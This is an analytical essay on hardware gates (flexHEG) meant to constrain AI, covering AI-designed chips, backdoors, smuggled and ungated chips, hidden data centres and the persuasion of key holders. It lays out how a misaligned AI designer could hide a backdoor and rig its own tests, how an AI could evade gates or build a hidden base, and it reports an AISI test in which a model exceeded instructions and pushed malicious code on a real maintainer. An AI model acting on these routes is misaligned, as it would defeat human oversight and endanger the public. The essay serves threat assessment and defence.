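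AI agents are inventing designs as well as implementing them. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a processor called Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor in tests before manufacture. The figure was 3.83 on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning. People chose the 25 test programs, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

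A large AI chip has roughly 150 times the area of the ChipOmni design, and people still lead projects of that size. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has been built and works, unlike the agents' solo designs. It went from initial design to the factory in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members, which is still very fast. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI explored possible implementations, sped up the cycle of design and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI's earlier announcement also credited its own engineers and the chip company Broadcom.

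AI is much less reliable across a range of projects than these successes suggest. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on taking designs from specification to layout. Only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones met the requirements, and the agents often failed to repair faults that their tools had already diagnosed. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent scored 16.6% on a deliberately difficult test in October 2026. That agent used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which a newer version has since replaced.

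On this evidence, AI is at level 1 for a complete chip and probably at level 2 for some parts, such as arithmetic circuits. A guarantee processor is more exposed than those levels might suggest, because it is far smaller than the AI chip it monitors and so much closer to what agents can already design alone.

### When the AI is already on the design team

An outside attacker needs both skill and access to the design and production chain, but an AI that the manufacturer uses as a designer already has that access. If the AI were misaligned, or if someone had tampered with its training, it could put a flaw into the design without breaking in, bribing anyone or touching a machine. There is no known case of an AI doing this, but manufacturers are giving AI more opportunities to do it.

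Design software could spread the problem across many companies. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, a major supplier of such software, planned to release a platform with seven specialised AI agents by the end of 2026. Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model that operates chip-design tools, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). If two rival blocs used the same model to design their guarantee processors, the model could give both the same backdoor. The processors' outputs would then match, so the device would not lock.

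Human review is the natural defence, but Krishna and colleagues found it to be the main bottleneck in their projects, so manufacturers will be tempted to let AI do the checking as well. In both the Design Conductor and ChipOmni projects, the system that designed the chip also wrote tests for it. This helps to find honest mistakes, but a dishonest designer could write tests that avoid a deliberate flaw.

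Independent AI checking is still weak. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write assertions, formal statements of what a circuit must do, for 83 designs. The assertions caught 18.3% of the defects the researchers then introduced, compared with 10.2% for the underlying model. They would presumably catch a smaller share of defects that a capable designer had tried to hide.

Defenders also benefit when designing a small processor takes hours instead of months, because each bloc can then create its own version with its own AI and tools. The blocs could also have the chips made in older factories that they control, where the larger features are easier to image. A guarantee processor may not need the newest manufacturing process, whose masks alone cost more than $30 million.

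### What equivalence checking can prove

Formal equivalence checking is the strongest test for changes made between one form of a design and the next. Let f be the approved circuit and g the one that came back from the design software, the factory's engineers or an AI. The checker looks for an input x for which:

f(x) ≠ g(x)

If it proves that no such x exists, the circuits behave identically on every input. For circuits with memory, it also has to show that they move between internal states in the same way.

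Ordinary testing can't give this assurance. When Krishna and colleagues' agent designed a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, it tested the circuit on about 100,000 random inputs as well as the official examples. If such a circuit had a backdoor that responded to a single 128-bit value, the random tests would have had about a 3 in 10^34 chance of hitting that value. An equivalence checker analyzes all the inputs at once, so it would report the value as a difference between f and g.

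A similar check compares the layout with the netlist, and ChipOmni's design passed such a check. Imaging can then compare the chip with the layout. Together these checks cover the whole path from code to silicon, and the software comparisons take few enough resources to run on every design.

All of this depends on f. If the backdoor is in the approved code, the checker will confirm that every later version includes it. To find that kind of flaw, defenders have to prove that the code meets a specification they wrote themselves. As with firmware, this is realistic mainly for simple designs. Equivalence checking also covers only what the digital description includes, so it would miss the charge on a hidden capacitor and secrets that leak through timing or power use. The defender must also get the checking software from someone other than the attacker. If an AI company supplied both the designer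 and the checker, customers would have to trust it for both the design and the check.

AI's progress in analogue design is therefore relevant. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), a team of agents running on Claude Opus 5 designed an analogue filter for medical devices, from choosing the circuit to producing the layout. None of these tests measures whether AI can hide a harmful component from experts, which is a different skill from designing a useful filter.

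### The level at which production fails

With ordinary commercial production, a level 2 attacker with access to one well-chosen point in the production chain could probably plant a working backdoor. If the manufacturer relies on AI to design the gate and reviews the work lightly, the AI could plant one with level 2 skill and no physical reach. In December 2026, AI was close to that skill level for small digital chips, but its success rates were low, so a hidden flaw would often come with visible mistakes.

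Full oversight raises the capability an attacker needs to level 3, and the attacker also needs people in several facilities. If defenders also prove the code correct and check every later form of the design against it, even a level 4 designer should be unable to insert a digital backdoor. A level 4 designer could still exploit physical effects that the checks leave out, and defenders would then have to rely on imaging to reveal a feature they might not know to look for.

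Timing also matters here in a way it doesn't for firmware or cryptography. A future AI can't plant a new flaw in a chip that has already been made, though it can discover accidental ones. A gate designed and made before AI reaches level 4 is therefore safe from backdoors planted by level 4 AI for as long as the chip stays in use.

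## Machines without a gate: existing chips and new factories

A gate restricts only the machine it is built into, so an attacker can avoid it by using ungated hardware. Using an existing ungated chip takes money or an account with a company that rents out chips. Making new ones takes a design and a factory, and the most advanced chip factories are among the hardest things people build.

### The stock of ungated chips

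By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch's figures also imply that the world's stock of computing power at the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning it could do as much work as that many Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during that year, so two thirds of it was less than a year old. Sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch's *AI chips*. If they keep that pace throughout 2026, the stock will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

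No existing chip is known to have the kind of gate flexHEG proposes, and the number of chips without one will keep growing until manufacturers start adding gates. The older chips would still work after that, and a chip can run trained models for longer than it stays useful for training the most advanced ones.

An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. An attacker with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 couldn't have bought one, but could have rented several by the hour. Renting can be done remotely, so an AI that had earned or stolen some money could do it too.

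Omohundro conceded in 2024 that surplus computing power and capable open models already existed. He would rely on proof gates on the machines that act in the world. But the DNA synthesisers and drones already in use, like existing chips, have no such gates.

### Smuggled chips and dummy servers

American export controls are the best available test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China despite the controls. It combines a count of chips that had left the legal supply chain, according to indictments and news reports, with a separate estimate of sales on the Chinese grey market. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's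 stock at the time and a third of China's.

Trade records also suggest a large leak. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller amounts in documents that name the chips. Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the total.

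The largest criminal case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants then filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them before a government inspection. The manufacturer's compliance team had earlier counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

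A contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Other cases were similar. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million of chips that they exported or tried to export (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Police later arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure" (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees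 charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026).

The smugglers needed money, contacts and false paperwork, but no knowledge of how a chip works. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can miss the swap, so a registry would have to require electronic proof of each chip's identity.

The cases also give a rough idea of what deterrence would take. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. In Petrie and Aarne's condition for deterrence, C + qL > G, that makes q about 0.25. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, $510 million worth of servers would bring in an extra $255 million (G). If smuggling itself costs little (C), the loss from getting caught (L) would have to be equivalent to more than $1 billion.

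These numbers come from a system with no registry and no compulsory location checks, so a flexHEG agreement should do better. Governments are also still tightening the rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

### Counting, converting and watching the old chips

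*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes starting with a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. Owners would then send some chips back to have flexHEG protections added. The rest would stay on a register, and inspectors would visit a random selection to check that the registered owners still had them and had not gathered them into a secret cluster.

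The registry would also list data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check that a factory was not making unregistered AI chips and that its machines were at their registered locations. Chips could report their approximate location, and cameras could monitor installed clusters between visits. When a protected device broke, its owner might have to send it to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a working device as scrap.

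A census looks feasible because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. Aarne and Petrie expect very high but not perfect coverage. A government could press companies to falsify their records, and nobody could prove that the government had no secret data centre.

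Intelligence agencies would look for what the census missed. They could study satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigate suspicious companies and notice when prominent AI researchers suddenly changed their behaviour. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

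Someone also has to define which chips count, and Aarne and Petrie cite the American export rules as evidence that a workable definition is possible. After the government revised its definition in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the definition covered the right chips even though enforcement was weak.

Gaming chips are an awkward case because the best ones are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. A company or state that bought enough for a large cluster would attract attention, and Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models across many home computers is unlikely ever to be practical.

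The size of cluster that inspectors can reliably find matters a great deal for training. Take the limit of 10^26 operations from the earlier flexHEG example. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The time needed to reach the limit is then:

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
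| 10,000 | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |

A system that reliably found clusters of 10,000 chips but missed those of 1,000 would block most secret training at the larger scale. It would do little to stop people from running models that someone else had trained.

### Whether small leaks stay small

Critics of limits on computing power argue that better algorithms will let people do more and more with whatever chips escape control. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms also improve the largest models, so actors with the most computing power should stay ahead and could use their better AI to defend everyone else. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the moving frontier and does not have to hold the rest of the world below a fixed level of capability.

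The cost of AI is falling fast enough to weaken this argument. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. An attacker with a thousandth of a leading company's budget could afford the same work after about 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which would reduce the $1 million to between $10,000 and $40,000 after two years.

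These figures measure the cost of running models and exclude the cost of training them. Someone has to train a capable model before anyone can run it cheaply. A benchmark score is also only a rough guide to whether a model could help with an attack.

Better hardware can explain only a small part of the fall. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. Most of the remaining tenfold improvement probably comes from better models and software, much of which also works on old chips. A hidden stock of chips would therefore become more useful each year even if its owner replaced none of them.

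Aarne and Petrie also argue that people with only a few ungated chips would pose little threat because they couldn't get powerful models. That depends on developers keeping their models' weights private, and many publish them. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures.

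The outcome then depends on whether defenders can use their lead well. In software they have a fair chance, since they can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. Epoch's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three months is a short time and open models had not yet reached that level by the time of the polls. A head start may be worth less in biology, because a defender with a better model still has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, while the attacker may need to succeed only once.

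A small share of the world's chips can still be a lot of computing power. The median estimate of chips smuggled to China was 3% of the world's stock, which was comparable to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. The smuggled chips were probably spread among many owners, but a government that gathered them in one place could have competed at the frontier.

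Running an existing open model on ungated chips takes level 1 skill at most, and no physical reach if the user rents them. Secretly training a frontier-scale model takes level 2 skill in AI research. It also takes thousands of chips, a site and a power supply, which an AI would have to obtain through people. Claim P4, that gates on chips limit what AI can do, is much more plausible for the largest training runs than for harm that an existing open model could help with.

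### Having a design, finding a foundry and owning a factory

To make its own chips, an AI needs a design, and then either a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) or a factory of its own.

A chip design is a set of files that describes the chip's physical layout. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees. AI agents can already design small chips alone, and a thief could copy the files for a large one. An AI could therefore obtain a chip design without acting in the physical world, perhaps at level 2.

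The foundry is a much stronger point of control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a rule it enforced would cover almost the whole supply. An attacker would have to deceive the foundry or win over its staff. Chinese companies have reportedly used proxies to have chips made abroad.

The last option is to own a factory, so that nobody else has to agree. If a country with its own factories stopped adding flexHEG protections to its chips, the other parties could only negotiate or retaliate.

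### What a leading-edge factory needs

The most complex machines in such a factory use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each weighs about 165 tons. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Even TSMC can't make a finished AI chip without these suppliers. The silicon wafers must be extremely pure and smooth, since slight flaws can ruin a chip.

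IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* separates the explicit knowledge that chipmaking requires from the talent and know-how. A newcomer can acquire explicit knowledge by research, licensing, reverse engineering or theft, and AI should help a lot with this. Much of the know-how is tacit. Engineers have learned it by running particular machines and have never fully written it down, so an AI would have to get it from them or learn it by making chips.

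The importance of know-how shows up in the yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer, and a chip works only if none lands on it. With D defects per square centimetre and a chip of area A:

yield = e^(−DA)

A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. In a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of such chips work. In one with 0.5, fewer than 2% do. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the yields would be 90% and 61%. Real designs can switch off a faulty part and use the rest, so usable yields are higher. But a factory that is good enough for small chips may still produce very few working large ones, and improving its yield on large chips means finding the causes of thousands of tiny defects.

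### China's effort as a benchmark for level 3

China's attempt to build its own chip supply is the nearest thing to a test of what a state programme can do. China has large factories, many engineers and strong reasons to succeed, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that SMIC, its leading foundry, is still stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing because export controls keep better equipment out. The article estimates that, even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, the total computing power of the chips it makes would be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

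SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* rates SMIC's capacity more highly, conservatively estimating 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies (the main processor pieces) each year. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because a die needs high-bandwidth memory to become a finished AI chip, and China appears to be short of that memory. Each Ascend chip also does less work than one of Nvidia's latest.

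China's effort has therefore produced usable ungated chips but not an independent leading-edge factory. No country has one, because the leading supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. On this evidence, building one takes at least level 3 skill and a state's land, money and industry for many years. A level 4 AI might find the right process with far fewer experiments, but it would still have to build the machines and wait for the wafers, which take months to process.

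Older factories are a more realistic source of ungated chips, and many more companies and countries have them. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, used a 16-nanometre process. The H100 costs about six times as much and does 17 times as much computation per dollar, so matching one H100 takes roughly 100 P100s. A modern chip made on the old process would do better than the P100, since some of the H100's improvement came from its design and from less precise arithmetic.

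Such chips would use far more electricity, which makes a large cluster easier to find. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is a serious handicap in competing to train the best model, but it is plenty for running many copies of an existing one. An AI at level 2 could probably get useful chips from an older process if it had a willing foundry. A state with its own 7-nanometre factories can already do so without help from AI.

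### What robots could do in 2026

Leading chip factories are already highly automated. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and software decides where each batch goes next. There may be few people on the production floor during normal operation. Automated biology laboratories can likewise mix, heat and measure samples under software control. But in both, people install the equipment, supply the materials, repair what breaks and work out why a process has stopped giving good results.

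An AI that took over a factory's software could therefore direct production for a while but would soon depend on human technicians. General-purpose robots might eventually replace the technicians. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general language models could control a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

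These results are impressive for robots, but a factory needs much better results. A robot with a 96% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step repair only 44% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Repairing an EUV machine is also much harder than packing car parts. In December 2026, an AI trying to make chips would still have had to act through people.

### A hidden industrial base

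In the online discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter imagined an AI that ignored everyone else's infrastructure, gated or not. It would hide underground or off the planet and have self-replicating machines build whatever it needed to take over. The commenter thought decent robotics would be enough to start and that progress in robotics was speeding up.

The danger depends largely on how long the base takes to double in size. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year and ten months if each takes a month. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has built an industrial system that can copy itself. To copy itself without outside help, the base would have to reproduce the whole chain of suppliers behind every machine it used. Until then it would have to buy parts, and each purchase would leave evidence for investigators to find.

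The base would also need energy. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt of computing underground would have to release about a gigawatt of heat somewhere. Even a very capable AI couldn't avoid this, although it might get more useful work from each watt or disguise the site as an ordinary factory.

The whole project would take level 4 skill and physical reach through the AI's own robots. A smaller version is possible much earlier, because an AI at level 2 could use hired staff to run a modest data centre of second-hand chips under a real company's name, without needing to replicate anything.

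Replying to the commenter's scenario, Omohundro called hidden AI a potentially huge problem. Omohundro's designs for a safe long-term future require every AI to run on one proven infrastructure. The highest risk would come before that infrastructure exists, when an adversarial AI would hide and gather resources. Omohundro suggested networks of sensors proven to transmit only when they detect a specified situation, such as an illegal data centre. Rival countries might accept these sensors on their own territory because they couldn't be used for general spying. Omohundro added that the dynamics were not yet clear.

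The sensors would need their own gates, tamper-resistant casings and trusted manufacture, and they would have to cover every place where someone might hide a data centre. Even on Petrie and Aarne's timetable, which covers only AI chips, the dangerous period would last into the 2030s.

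## People who run the hardware, hold the keys and write the rules

Every protection described so far depends on people. Factory staff make the chips, technicians install and repair them, inspectors check the seals, key holders sign the updates, and officials and voters decide what rule the gate enforces. An attacker who wins over enough of these people doesn't have to break the protections themselves. The number needed varies a great deal from group to group.

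| People | What they could do for an attacker | How many the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Give access to a device, or pass off tampering as a repair | One at each site |
| Inspectors | Overlook a broken seal or a missing chip | Everyone on the visit |
| Factory staff and overseers | Let a machine print an unapproved design | Several at once, from rival blocs |
| Key holders | Sign an update that loosens the rule | A fixed number, such as 5 of 7 |
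| Officials and voters | Loosen the rule lawfully | A majority |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the factory's overseers publish their procedures. The main attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Publication would let independent experts look for weaknesses, but it would also let everyone else work out which jobs matter most.

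### Technicians, inspectors and factory staff

The formula for inspectors' odds of catching a bad chip also gives an attacker's odds of finding one person who will grant access. If a site has 20 technicians and a particular deception works on 5% of people, independently of one another, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one technician who falls for it. Training that cut the 5% to 1% would still leave an 18% chance.

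Staff may also weaken a safeguard because it gets in their way. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

Large groups can keep a secret, too. The flexHEG designers cite Volkswagen, which sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. The scheme involved dozens of employees and lasted for years. It came out in 2015, after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The employees worked for a company that wanted the result, so nobody had to trick or blackmail them. Technicians whose own government wants to escape an agreement would be in the same position.

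Vetting offers limited protection. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994 for more than $2 million and passed two lie-detector tests during those years.

None of this required AI, but AI reduces the work of approaching many people with a message written for each of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails (messages that try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving something away) to 101 volunteers in four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person corrected the AI's work. In a 2025 test by Heiding and the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails, so results vary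 widely with the audience and the message. A click is only the first step of an attack, but if each of 20 technicians has an 11% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 90%.

Voices are no safer as proof of identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people who listened to recordings of real voices and AI copies took a copy for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. They recognised a copy as AI-made only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues.

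Attackers can also join the staff. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, according to *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years' work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) appears to refer to the same incident. So an AI may try to recruit an unwitting helper without being asked. AISI adds that examples like these don't show how effective such influence is.

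The usual defence is to require two people for anything sensitive and to forbid staff from acting on an email or a voice alone. If the 20 technicians work in ten fixed pairs, and the deception that has a 5% chance of fooling each technician must fool both members of a pair, the attacker's chance drops from 64% to about 2.5%. That figure assumes that the two members judge independently, but a junior technician may defer to a senior one.

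### Five signatures out of seven

Threshold signing applies the same idea to updates. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, each device holds a list of n authorised signers and accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed it. The device ignores signatures from strangers and counts each signer once. If an attacker has an independent chance p of controlling each signer, the chance of controlling at least k is the sum, for every i from k to n, of:

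C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. With 5 of 7 signatures needed and p = 0.1, the sum is 21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7, or about 0.00018. The attacker gets a bad update through about once in 5,700 attempts.

A signature threshold also lets signers block good updates. If an update needs five signatures, three corrupt or frightened signers can delay the repair of a known flaw.

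| Chance of controlling each signer | Passing a bad update (5 of 7) | Blocking a good one (3 of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 97% |

At p = 0.1, blocking is about 145 times as likely to succeed as forging. An attacker who already knows of a firmware flaw may need only the delay.

The small numbers in the table assume that the signers fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause yields all seven signatures, such as a flaw in the signing device they all use or a false emergency they all believe, the total risk at p = 0.1 rises from 0.02% to just over 1%, almost all of it from the shared cause. If any message that sways one signer sways them all, seven signers protect no better than one, and the risk is 10%.

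The protection can also be lost over time. If an attacker has a 10% chance each year of gaining control of any given signer, and keeps those already gained, then after ten years the chance of controlling a given signer is 65%, and the chance of controlling at least five of the seven is 54%. If the authority replaced every signer and key each year, so that the attacker had to start again, the chance of the attacker controlling five or more at any point in the decade would be about 0.2%.

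Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range. That is practical, but attackers will look for the easiest vote that gives them what they want. At p = 0.1, a 4-of-7 rule fails about 0.27% of the time, 15 times as often as 5 of 7. If the adjustable number is a cap on computation, even the highest permitted value has to be safe. An update may also change who the signers are and how many votes later updates need, so an attacker who wins one vote might use it to gain control of later updates.

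### What AI can do in a 14-minute chat

It is hard to estimate p for an AI that argues well, but the best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

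| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the topics, had paid research time and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the coaching made no statistically significant difference.

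AI's lead came mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

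In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

By September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

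Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower approach by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the same followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

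For a gate, this is reassuring about influence through everyday use, but less so about a signer who asks an AI adviser whether to approve an update, because that conversation is about exactly the subject the attacker cares about. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of the participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, and only a small fraction acknowledged its part in their decision. Following good advice is sensible, so the 86% doesn't measure how many would follow a harmful suggestion. But people who don't notice an influence won't report it to a security officer. If all seven signers rely on the same model to summarise a long technical update, its summary is also a shared cause of the kind that defeats the threshold.

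### From a donated pound to a breach of duty

A participant who gives away part of a £1 bonus loses almost nothing, while a signer who approves a forged update breaks an oath, betrays colleagues and risks prison. Participants had also agreed to take part and were talking to strangers about questions on which many had no firm view. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and say that persuasion may work differently when more is at stake. None of the experiments involved vetted staff whose job was to refuse.

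The experiments may also understate what an attacker could do. The researchers' AI had one conversation, offered no money and made no threats. A real attacker can combine argument with bribery and lies, keep trying for months, and start with employees who are in debt or resent their employer. It also doesn't have to change anyone's values, because a loyal signer who is deceived into believing the update fixes a dangerous flaw will sign it out of duty. Ordinary persuasion experiments provide little evidence about that kind of deception.

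As a rough calculation, suppose seven signers each have a 10% chance of approving a bad update, and persuasion moves them as much as it moved the participants in Velez and colleagues' study. Eight weeks of quiet argument would raise each signer's chance to 11%, and the chance that at least five sign from 0.018% to 0.028%. One open conversation with each signer would raise the individual chance to 31% and the chance that at least five sign to 3.3%. Trained signers are surely harder to persuade than survey participants, so 3.3% is probably too high for argument alone.

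The experiments suggest some defences. Because the effects fade, an authority could hold two votes several months apart on any change that loosens a rule. It could also limit AI advisers to short written statements, which would remove most of their advantage over people. A brief lesson about AI helps protect people against political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Delay conflicts with the need to repair flaws quickly, but an attacker can present almost any change as an urgent repair, so the two votes would have to apply to every change that loosens a rule, even a repair.

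### Changing the rule lawfully

An attacker who persuades the people who write the rules doesn't need a forged signature or a corrupt technician. The signers approve the update because the proper authority asked for it, and every gate then enforces the new rule.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with drug regulation, in which a company must prove to government-appointed experts that its product meets certain standards. For AI, society would agree on the standards and the hardware would enforce them automatically. Automation removes officials who might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but also those who might refuse to carry out a foolish new rule. If devices must renew their licence every three months, a mistaken vote could affect every chip within that time.

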